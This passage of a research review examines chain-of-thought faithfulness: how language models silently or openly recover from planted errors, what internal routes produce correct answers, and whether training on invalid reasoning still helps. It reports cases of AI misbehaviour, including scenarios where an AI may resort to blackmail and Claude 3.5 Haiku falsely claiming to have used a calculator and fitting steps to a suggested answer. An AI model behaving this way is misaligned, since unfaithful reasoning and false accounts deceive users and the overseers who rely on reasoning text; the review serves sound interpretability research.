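Yee and colleagues infer that distinct mechanisms produce faithful and unfaithful recoveries. They borrow the argument from neuropsychology, where researchers look for conditions that affect two abilities differently. Their results contradict the claim in their discussion that whatever increased faithful recoveries decreased unfaithful ones, and vice versa. Large errors increased both kinds in Llama 3, and GPT-4 showed more of both kinds on all four problem sets when the error was in a copied number instead of a calculated one.

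Even where the two rates move in opposite directions, a single mechanism could be responsible. The network might compute one signal of how wrong a number looks. When the signal is weak, the model uses the number. When it is stronger, the model continues with the correct value and no comment, and when it is very strong, the model remarks on the error or redoes the sum. A larger error strengthens the signal in every case, so some cases move from no recovery to an unfaithful one, and others from an unfaithful recovery to a faithful one. The unfaithful rate rises if the first group is bigger and falls if the second is. This would explain why the unfaithful rate falls for GPT-4, which readily shows its corrections, and rises for Claude 3 Opus, which seldom does.

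The two-mechanism account doesn't fit every result. With typos in the text, Claude's faithful recoveries on GSM8K fell even though it recovered more often overall, but the drop was only from about seven cases to three. Better evidence for two mechanisms would be finding one part of the network whose removal stops only unfaithful recoveries and another whose removal stops only faithful ones. Changing the input text can't provide that evidence. The experiments do establish that a model can recover from an error without showing how, and that models differ greatly in how often they do this.

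### Text the model would not have written

The main objection to treating recovery as a sign that written reasoning goes unused is that a model might ignore an inserted error but still depend heavily on its own text. A model that has just written "6 × 24 =" probably gives 154 almost no chance of coming next, so if researchers insert it in place of 144, ignoring it may be sensible error handling. Human writing is full of typos that don't affect the rest of the passage, and a model trained to predict such writing should learn to ignore them. In text the model writes itself, the words and the activations behind them normally agree, so it can still rely on what it has written.

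The effect of error size in Yee and colleagues' first experiment fits the objection, since all three models were more likely to disregard the less plausible number. They also examined 74 flawed solutions that GPT-4 had written without interference, and only seven contained the kind of calculation error they had planted. But error size didn't always matter. When Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, increased a number by one, doubled it, or doubled it and added three, the share of wrong answers from Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, varied by no more than four percentage points.

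Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested the objection more directly. They gave reasoning models fictional scenarios in which an AI system working for a company may resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. They inserted sentences into the reasoning that might discourage this, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Sentences the researchers wrote or copied from other reasoning texts mostly had little effect. The researchers also had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and picked one with the intended meaning. Sentences chosen this way had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

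So an experiment that inserts text the model didn't write can badly underestimate how much the model's own text matters. It is less clear how far this applies to arithmetic, because a model can check a planted sum against the question but has no similar way to check whether it should have doubts about blackmail.

The objection applies only when the model ignores the inserted error. If a model follows a number it would never have written, the text clearly affects the answer.

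### Reasoning models

Reasoning models often correct planted errors openly. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took nine reasoning models' correct solutions to 600 competition mathematics problems. They cut each solution at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and altered the text there in one of seven ways. Some alterations were meant to mislead the model, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, and others were only distracting, such as a Wikipedia paragraph. Each model then continued its own solution eight times.

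For most models and alterations to the reasoning, most answers to nearly every problem were still correct. When researchers inserted an invented fact about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. About 15% of sentences in unaltered reasoning expressed doubt. This share jumped after an alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences.

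von Recum and colleagues consider doubt central to recovery. Their best evidence is that paraphrasing the reasoning removed much of the doubt and also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration. But a paraphrase changes many things at once. When they forced the models to write "Wait" after a wrong step in logic problems, the share of problems with a majority of correct answers rose by less than one percentage point, although there was little room for improvement. They did not sort the recoveries into silent and explicit ones, so their results don't give a rate for either.

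Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, report far more silent recovery. They tested Qwen3-4B and three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They had GPT-5 write the opening of a solution with an arithmetic error in its first calculation, and placed it at the start of each model's thinking. The model then finished thinking and wrote its answer for the user. On GSM8K, the three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 recovered silently in 55% to 77% of cases, meaning that they ended their thinking with a wrong result but then gave the right answer. They corrected the error while thinking in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B recovered silently in 20% of cases and corrected the error while thinking in 43%.

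Phan and colleagues call this "hidden self-correction", but the correction is mostly visible in their printed examples. One problem concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted error is "3 + 4 = 6", and the model's thinking ends at $20. In its answer to the user, the model writes out the solution again, with 3 + 4 = 7 and nine eggs left to sell, and reaches $18. The correction is silent because the model never mentions the earlier mistake. But a reader can see where the $18 comes from, and the recovery would count as faithful under the rule that Yee and colleagues used.

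To check whether the models were simply solving the problem again, Phan and colleagues removed the question from the prompt. The three imitators still recovered in 41% to 67% of cases. In the duck example, however, the flawed reasoning contains the 3, the 4, the 16 and the $2, so the model could redo the calculation without seeing the question. Their test for memorised answers is more convincing. On newly written problems with different numbers, the same three models recovered silently in more than 68% of cases.

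They also ran the models on GSM8K without planting any errors. In at most 1.9% of all solutions, the thinking reached a wrong result but the final answer was right. A fairer comparison counts only the solutions whose thinking ended in a wrong result. The models still answered roughly 5% to 11% of these correctly, far below the rates for planted errors. The foreign text may explain some of the difference, but so may the choice of problems. Models make their own mistakes mostly on problems they find hard, while the planted errors fell on easy and hard problems alike.

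### When models follow the error

A model can recover from an error only if it can get the correct value some other way, so recovery should be less common on harder problems. Jia and Mu found this pattern in Gemma 2 9B. When they edited one step in its correct solutions and had it continue, it gave a wrong answer in 4% of cases on GSM8K, 22% on MMLU and 41% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The kinds of edit differed between these sets, but the contrast was even larger when they changed numbers in both an easy and a hard task, with wrong answers in 4% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic.

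Some of the 41% came from a scoring program that marked correct answers as wrong. In a random sample that people checked, the rates for the three sets were 0%, 15% and 24%, which is the same order as before. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 followed the errors less often, in 3% to 17% of cases.

The split between silent and explicit recovery was much less stable. An AI judge classified between 4% and 89% of Gemma's recoveries as silent, depending on how Jia and Mu worded its instructions. Human annotators agreed most with the judge's labels under the wording that produced 89%. Any published rate of silent recovery based on a single AI judge therefore needs a human check.

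Jia and Mu's results support the claim that a model can replace a bad step on easy tasks. They don't show whether the model was using the original, correct step, so they don't establish Jia and Mu's stronger conclusion that reasoning on easy tasks is "decorative" and that models ignore it.

The position of an error also matters, but the findings appear to conflict. Jia and Mu found that 33.5% of answers were wrong when the edit came a quarter of the way through the reasoning, and 22.5% when it came three quarters of the way through. Von Recum and colleagues also found early alterations more harmful. They add that models struggled when *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) placed misleading text at the very start of the thinking. But in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), a wrong number in the second step of a GSM8K solution cut a small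 model's accuracy by about 15%, while one in the last of four steps cut it by 52%. The later error probably did more harm because the last step usually states the answer, which leaves the model no further steps in which to recover.

A wrong final result in the reasoning can mislead even strong reasoning models. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991, which it did correctly. They then changed one digit of the product in its reasoning and gave the reasoning back with the question, under the words "Below is your previous thought". R1 redid the multiplication and reached a final addition of the right two numbers, but gave the altered product as their sum. This is the reverse of a silent correction, because the model's steps were correct but it took the wrong result from the text.

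On six word problems with one digit altered in the reasoning, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the wrong digit every time, while OpenAI's o3-mini never did. Kimi and Doubao still adopted it when Cui and colleagues told them the earlier thinking was wrong and to ignore it. The sample is tiny, and the altered reasoning arrived as part of the user's message, which a model may have reason to trust. A single digit in the middle of a fifteen-digit product is also hard to verify without a long written calculation, and R1 adopted the wrong digit even when it wrote out the calculation.

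## Where does the right answer come from after a wrong step?

DeepSeek-R1 adopted a wrong product from text presented as its own earlier thinking, while other models answered correctly without mentioning the errors planted in theirs. We can't explain this difference from the text, because several different computations would produce the same words.

In the pencil problem, a silent correction might read "6 × 24 = 154. 154 − 18 = 126." There are at least four ways the model could have arrived at 126:

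| Route | Where the 126 comes from | What should follow if this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Attention fetches the 6, the 24 and the 18 from the question, and the layers redo the calculation | Blocking attention to the question stops the recovery, and recoveries are rare when the calculation is long |
| Early answer | The model had the final answer, 14, before it wrote the wrong step | The activations before that step reveal the answer, and changing them changes the answer |
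| Unwritten value | The layers computed 144 at the equals sign, but "154" came out | 144 had a high probability when "154" came out, and replacing the activations at the equals sign stops the recovery |
| Recall | The model saw this problem and its solution in training | The recovery disappears when the problem has new numbers |

The routes can also combine. A model might remember that 6 × 24 is 144 and work out the rest.

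Nobody appears to have traced a naturally occurring silent correction inside a model, from the wrong step to the right answer. Barez and colleagues recommend causal tests of this kind to check CoT explanations, but the studies they cite on silent error correction examined only the models' text and answers. The internal evidence for each route therefore comes from related cases, some more similar than others.

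### Recomputing from the question

Recomputation requires a model to do arithmetic without writing it down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) show how one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does this. They trained a more interpretable network to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks. The units of this network, called features, often respond to a recognisable concept, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers graphed which features drove which others, then suppressed some of those features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

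For "36+59=", the graph splits into parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. Another finds the last digit, with a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promoting a sum that ends in 5. The model combines the estimate and the last digit to get 95.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, and it differs from the one in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to add through a separate process.

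The model gave its explanation after the answer, in reply to a second question, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the 95 and isn't a case of unfaithful CoT. The more relevant finding for silent corrections is that the model completed the sum in one forward pass.

Haiku could also do two dependent steps without writing the first. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it wrote 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards writing 9, but they also activated features that used the 9 to get 27, because the prompt contained a further step. Computing 6 × 24 − 18 = 126 has the same structure, with larger numbers.

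Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain the part of a recomputed correction that most needs explaining, which is why a model would attend to the 24 in the question when a written 154 is much closer.

### Having the answer early

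A model that already had 14 could still write the correct 126 by working backwards, since 14 × 9 = 126. Lindsey and colleagues found Haiku doing something similar. They asked it for five times the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and told it that a person had got 4. Haiku wrote 0.8 for the cosine. According to the graph, it got this by dividing the suggested 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for either number made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku's reasoning arrived at those instead.

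When the researchers suggested no answer, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, although the method could have missed one. But on a problem involving the square root of 0.64, Haiku did take the square root of 64, as it claimed, and got the right result whatever answer the researchers suggested.

So a model can choose a step to fit an answer. In the cosine case, though, the user supplied the answer, and working backwards from it made the steps agree with one another, whereas the steps in a silent correction disagree.

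To find out whether a model has its own answer before it starts reasoning, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the model's activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on five small Gemma and Qwen models answering yes-or-no questions, using activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 on questions about anachronisms, social behaviour and sports, and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most.

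Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations along the direction that the probe had found. This flipped answers more often than an equally large push in a random direction. But they applied the push at every token of the reasoning, so it could have flipped answers by changing what the model wrote. In one example, the altered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answered accordingly. The experiment shows that the direction influences the answer, but it doesn't show that the model had settled on an answer before it started to write.

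Bad reasoning can also change an early answer. On the anachronism questions, the probes were almost perfect and reasoning helped most of the models little. But when the researchers replaced correct reasoning with reasoning that implied the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, at each point in their reasoning. They used a probe, made the model answer at once, and had another model read the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, well before the model reading the text could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved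 gradually.

Boppana and colleagues also measured how much faster the probe's accuracy rose than the reader's. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the harder questions accuracy from the text rose almost as fast as accuracy from the activations. For GPT-OSS, the difference fell much less, from 0.435 to 0.227.

A probe may also succeed only because it detects the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on synthetic puzzles in which a model considers several candidates. Sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B first wrote its answer in the conclusion, their probe identified the answer 18% of the time, which is about chance. One token before, it succeeded 86% of the time. Just before the model named a candidate it would not choose, a probe identified that candidate 97% of the time,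 but a probe for the final answer succeeded only 22% of the time, against 19% by chance.

Han and colleagues found the reverse on MMLU questions, using another model and a different kind of probe. The final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. This agrees with what Boppana and colleagues found on similar questions, but the task may not be the cause of the reversal, because the model and the probe also differed.

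Early answers seem less likely in mathematics, where researchers have mostly looked for silent corrections. Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to predict, before the first word of reasoning, whether the model would solve a problem. The probes were right 60% to 76.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But a probe could predict success by recognising hard problems, without reading the answer. BERT, an older language model given only the text of the prompt, was right 53.5% to 69.1% of the time.

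Afzal and colleagues also interrupted Llama halfway through its reasoning and told it to give the answer if it already had one. Across the three problem sets, its reply matched its eventual answer in 28% to 42% of cases. These figures probably underestimate what the model had worked out, since the match was only 57% to 88% even with 99% of the reasoning complete. Still, they give little support to the idea that the answer is usually ready early. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) likewise reports that activations generally contain limited information about later reasoning, except on tasks with a regular structure.

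### Holding the right value behind a wrong word

The unwritten-value route requires the activations to contain something other than the word the model outputs. The 9 in (4 + 5) × 3 meets this condition, since Haiku used it and never wrote it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives broader evidence, using a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer, applies the network's final conversion step to it and lists the tokens that score highest. The new method, the Jacobian lens, first multiplies the activation by a matrix J. For an activation h at layer ℓ and position t, J is the average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t) over many texts and over all positions t′ from t onwards. J estimates how a small change in the activation would typically alter the model's present and later output.

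While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens readings included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the output. In the last few layers, the readings switched to the next token. A correct 144 might similarly be present in the middle layers while the model writes "154". When the researchers suppressed the representations the lens detects, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex unwritten reasoning. But these tests don't settle what happens when a model writes a wrong number. In the puzzles Han and colleagues used, the activations mostly reflected the candidate about to appear.

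Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, seem to offer much more direct evidence. They used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve GSM8K problems with reasoning, and saved the activations at every token. They then asked for an immediate answer to the same problem, replaced the activation at the last position of the prompt with a saved one, and let the model continue.

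For all but six of the 1,319 problems, at least one such replacement led Llama to the right answer, including nearly all the problems it had got wrong with reasoning. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the activations from a failed solution can still contain enough information to solve the task.

That doesn't mean the activations contained the answer. The researchers tried every token at about half the layers, which can add up to thousands of attempts per problem, and they counted a problem as a success if any attempt worked. The pattern of successes would also be odd if the activations stored the answer. In Llama, activations from verbs worked 42% of the time, while those from the results of calculations worked only 19% of the time. Activations from the first quarter of the reasoning worked better than those from the last quarter, even though more of the problem had been solved by then.

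A more likely explanation for many of the successes is that the replacement made the model write out a solution while the question was still in its context. Mehrafarin and colleagues report that activations from verbs and names more often led to successful written reasoning. The content of the activations did matter, because only 21% of the successful replacements still worked with random vectors of the same size. A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), found that a simple probe can distinguish the activations that work from those that don't. But the ones that work might carry information about the solution, or they might just make the model reason step by step.

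### Recalling the answer

Recall and calculation are hard to separate inside a model. The last-digit pathway that Lindsey and colleagues found depends on a memorised addition table for single digits. They also asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it reached Austin partly through an unwritten intermediate step, Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. But the graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so a remembered association and a two-step inference both contributed to the answer.

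None of these studies traced a model recalling a memorised solution to a whole problem. The evidence for such recall comes from signs of contamination in the search for natural silent corrections. Memorisation can't explain every recovery, because models also recovered silently on newly written problems.

Mehrafarin and colleagues found that Llama solved 84.6% of the GSM8K problems with reasoning but only 8.7% when it had to answer immediately. If it had memorised most of the final answers, or could work them out before it began to write, it should have done much better without reasoning. It could still have memorised the text of some solutions and continued a familiar one after writing a wrong number.

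### Written numbers that the model uses

All four routes bypass the written number. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, argue that models usually do use that number, much as a program stores a value in a variable and reads it back later. They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on two tasks with long chains of dependent steps. One was multi-digit multiplication, and the other was finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. In the grid task, the best total at each cell is the number in that cell plus the larger of the best totals above it and to its left.

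The model was almost always right when it wrote out its steps, but without them it began to struggle at three-digit by three-digit multiplication and failed completely on larger numbers. Zhu and colleagues then removed words such as "carry" from the training solutions, leaving only numbers and symbols, and the model did about as well.

To test whether the model used the written values, *Silent Corrections and Filler Tokens* changed one number in the model's solution and had it continue from there. In 8493 × 7, changing a carry from 2 to 4 made the next digit 7 instead of 5, and the model gave 59,471 instead of 59,451, as someone following the written steps would. On both tasks, the model followed the altered text in a large share of cases, even though the question and the activations at positions before the changed number were still available.

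In these experiments, the exceptions come closest to being silent corrections with a known cause. In 7967 × 1000, Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9. The model used the 9 to work out the next digit but still gave the correct product. They infer that it had learned to copy a number when multiplying by 1, instead of assembling the digits it had just written. Such shortcuts were the most common reason that a change in a multiplication didn't have the expected effect.

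This evidence has limits too. The model was small, and its training solutions followed a fixed procedure, which did little to teach it that a written number might be wrong. The grid results may also overstate how much the model used the text. Changing a total that isn't on the best path often doesn't change the correct answer, so a model that ignored the change would still give the expected answer in those cases.

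### Why a model uses some written numbers and not others

The 7967 × 1000 example shows that the same model can use a written number in one line and bypass it in the next, depending on whether a short alternative exists. Copying 7967 takes almost no computation, but multiplying two four-digit numbers takes many steps, which this model couldn't complete without writing them down.

Zhu and colleagues have some evidence about why writing the totals helps. In another version of the grid task, they replaced each written total with a single vector that the model fed back into its own input. They then trained probes to read the next total from the activations at the previous position. The probes could read complete totals only from around layer 20 on, so a later position would have few layers left in which to use an unwritten total.

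This also explains much of the difference in results between tasks. A large model can often answer an MMLU question from memory, so the answer is readable early and the reasoning adds little. Logical deduction and GPQA-Diamond questions more often require intermediate results, so the answer forms as the model writes. But a model that can answer without its written reasoning may still rely on it. The models that Cox and colleagues tested could judge anachronisms without reasoning, yet they still followed misleading text.

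Natural silent corrections should be most common when the model can get from the question to the correct value with little unwritten computation. The clearest example found fits this prediction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote nine minutes and then 21, and a model of this kind can add 16 and 5 in one forward pass, so the simplest explanation is that it recomputed the value. But the 21 may already have been in the activations when the model wrote "nine", and the text would look the same.

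## Does reasoning text have to be correct to improve accuracy?

A model can sometimes reach the right answer without using a number it has written in its reasoning. Written reasoning still improves accuracy on many tasks, so researchers have asked how much of the improvement depends on the reasoning being correct. They have tested this by putting invalid reasoning in the prompt, or by training models on reasoning that is wrong or belongs to a different problem.

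In both designs, the researchers control the text the model learns from. The model writes its own reasoning on new problems, and that reasoning may be correct even when the text the model learned from was not.

### Invalid examples in the prompt

In early work on chain of thought, researchers got models to reason by putting a few solved problems in the prompt. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the reasoning in these examples so that it no longer supported the answer. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid reasoning is 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid reasoning starts with how many more chocolates the sister has than Leah, 42 − 32 = 10, then continues with 10 + 35 = 45 and 45 − 6 = 39, where the 6 is unexplained.

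They tested several models on 800 GSM8K problems, including two versions of GPT-3 and Google's Flan-PaLM:

| Examples in the prompt | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5% | 51.5% | 64.4% |
| Valid reasoning in the wrong order | 23.1% | 31.0% | 64.2% |
| Reasoning about something else | 11.0% | 16.2% | 64.5% |

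With invalid examples, text-davinci-002 kept 81% of its accuracy, or 73% of its improvement over answers alone. The invalid examples still used the numbers in the question, stayed on its subject and put the steps in a sensible order. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers removed the order or the relevance, though the irrelevant examples also ended in wrong answers, which may have added to the damage. Flan-PaLM had already been trained on step-by-step solutions to similar problems, and none of the changes affected it much.

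Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly learned to reason before they saw the prompt, and that the examples showed them what kind of text to write. This fits the finding that when text-davinci-002 got the right answer after seeing invalid examples, its own reasoning was almost always valid. The experiment therefore shows that invalid examples can help a model, but it doesn't show that invalid reasoning by the model itself can help.

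Valid examples did have an advantage, which Wang and colleagues play down. Of the 196 problems that text-davinci-002 got right with only one of the two prompts, it got 134 right with the valid examples and 62 with the invalid ones.

*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, using OpenAI's Codex model. On average, Codex did nearly as well with invalid examples as with valid ones, and better than with examples that gave only answers. The researchers also found mistakes in three sets of examples that earlier work had treated as valid. An example in one set changed −41 to −61 halfway through and then gave −61 × −3 as 123.

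They describe the invalid reasoning as "completely illogical", but the example they print is only partly illogical. To evaluate "not ((not not True))", it correctly states the order of operations, drops a "not" because English supposedly doesn't permit multiple negatives, and then correctly evaluates "not True" as False, so a model could learn most of the procedure from it.

Later models also tolerate errors in the examples they are given. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports that invalid examples barely changed the accuracy of ChatGPT and GPT-4. But *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that when an example closely resembles the question, reasoning models may copy its steps and even its conclusion.

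### Training on wrong solutions

A prompt doesn't change the network's weights, so the model can still use what it has already learned. Training on bad reasoning is a harder test, because it adjusts the weights to make that reasoning more likely.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, further trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long solutions from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. They altered the solutions in different ways and measured average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems:

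| Solutions used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

(They print 56.7% for the model without further training, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

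Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. Their results show that training can succeed despite many local errors, but structure and content are hard to separate in these experiments. Replacing a step in a geometry problem with one from a counting problem changes both. Shuffling steps also changes their meaning, because "subtract this from the total" refers to something different, or to nothing, if the total hasn't appeared yet.

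The training data also favoured the correct digit even when 70% of the digits were randomized. If a fraction r of digits is replaced with random digits from 0 to 9, the correct digit appears with probability (1 − r) + r/10, and each wrong digit with probability r/10. At 70%, the correct digit has a probability of 37% and each wrong one 7%, so a model could learn which digit is most likely and write mostly correct numbers. At 100%, every digit has a probability of 10%, and the correct one is no longer favoured. This may be why accuracy held up at 70% and collapsed at 100%.

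Solutions with wrong answers can also contain plenty of good reasoning. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read ten such solutions from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten solutions with correct answers from the same model and found four fundamentally flawed.

Chandra and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, on different sets of solutions to MATH problems. It scored 23% after training on the larger model's solutions that reached the right answer, 19% on those that reached a wrong one, and 17% on correct solutions written by people. They suggest that models learn more easily from text that resembles their own. The score rose from 17% to 20% when the larger model paraphrased the human solutions, which supports this explanation.

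But resemblance couldn't make up for thoroughly bad reasoning. The researchers had the larger model write solutions full of invented formulas and false statements, and mixed these with its correct-answer solutions. The small model's score fell to 18% when the bad solutions made up a quarter of the mix, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when there were no others. It had scored 12% before any of this training.

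A larger replication supports the finding about ordinary wrong answers. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, sampled 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. Across several Qwen and Llama models, training on solutions with wrong answers gave 94.7% of the improvement from training on solutions with correct answers.

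Yu and colleagues found that training Qwen3-4B-Base on solutions with wrong answers raised its accuracy on those same problems from about 13% to 34.6%, so the model had not simply memorised the wrong answers. Training on solutions with correct answers raised it to 36.4%. They argue that the model mainly learned habits such as breaking a problem into parts and continuing through a long derivation.

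The wrong-answer set probably also contained harder problems, since models get those wrong more often, and this could have helped it. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that removing wrong-answer solutions from a training set lowered accuracy on a 2025 competition from 50.0% to 43.3%, but the filtering also removed many of the longest solutions and cut the set from about 1,000 solutions to 421.

### Training on reasoning from another maze

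In all these studies, the models could already write sensible text before the researchers trained them on bad reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) instead trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch on a task in which a program can check every step.

The model has to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Its training examples include a trace of A*, a standard search method. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and scores each cell n as f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It repeatedly picks the cell with the lowest f and adds that cell's open neighbours to the list. The trace records each cell that A* adds or picks. A checking program replays the trace and rejects it if, for example, it enters a wall or picks a cell that was never added.

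Valmeekam and colleagues trained some models on correct traces. For others, they shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each maze came with the correct path but a search of a different maze. Each model trained on 500,000 examples. The table gives the share of new mazes for which it found a valid path:

| Training mazes | Trace | Same type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
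| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 19.9% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 29.0% | 95.4% |

None of the traces the swapped-trace models generated passed the check, even when the path was correct. So a trace can be irrelevant to the maze and still come with a large gain in accuracy, including on some unfamiliar kinds of maze. The advantage persisted after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths. On mazes without loops, accuracy rose to 99.5% for the swapped-trace model and 89.6% for the correct-trace model.

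Swapped traces are irrelevant to the maze, yet they did better than correct ones, perhaps partly because they are easier to write. A correct trace must fit both the maze and every earlier line. Across all the test mazes, the correct-trace models wrote malformed traces in 31% to 36% of cases, against 4% to 10% for the swapped-trace models. This could explain some of the difference in performance, but not why swapped traces did so much better than no trace. The extra tokens may have let the network do more computation.

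### The same test in arithmetic

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group, reports a very different result for swapped traces on another task. The group trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems about related quantities, such as the number of animals in a marsh and the number of organs in each animal. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and a program can check whether each written step uses the right quantities and calculates correctly.

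| Trace used for training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| All sentences scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% |

Irrelevant reasoning didn't help in this task. The swapped-trace model still solved about 82% of familiar problems, a result Puduppully and colleagues emphasise, but the model with no trace did better. Short problems dominate the 82% average, and the network could solve most of them without writing anything. On problems with 20 operations, the swapped-trace model did little better than always answering 0, which would be right about 15% of the time.

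Puduppully and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar mazes have a different layout, while longer arithmetic problems need more steps that depend on one another. This might explain why the swapped-trace models did better on unfamiliar mazes than on longer arithmetic problems. It doesn't explain why swapped traces helped so much on familiar mazes but not on familiar arithmetic.

The scrambled traces were useful even though none of them passed the check. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model solved three times as many 15-operation problems as it did with no trace. But the scrambled part kept all its names and numbers, and the sentences after it were intact, so the text still contained information about the problem even though it was hard for a person to read.

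Models trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones. On problems with 23 operations, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers had an invalid trace. These 750 can't all be counted as silent corrections, because in 352 cases the program couldn't parse the trace. In another 234, a step used the wrong quantity but still got the right value, and in 119, the model later multiplied a wrong value by zero, so the error didn't affect the answer.

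### Does a pretrained model ignore what it writes?

The content of swapped traces never helped the maze models predict the path, so training did not encourage them to use it. A general language model has learned from ordinary text, in which earlier words usually do help to predict later ones. The maze results therefore show that a network can learn to succeed with irrelevant text, but not that a pretrained model ignores the content of its own reasoning.

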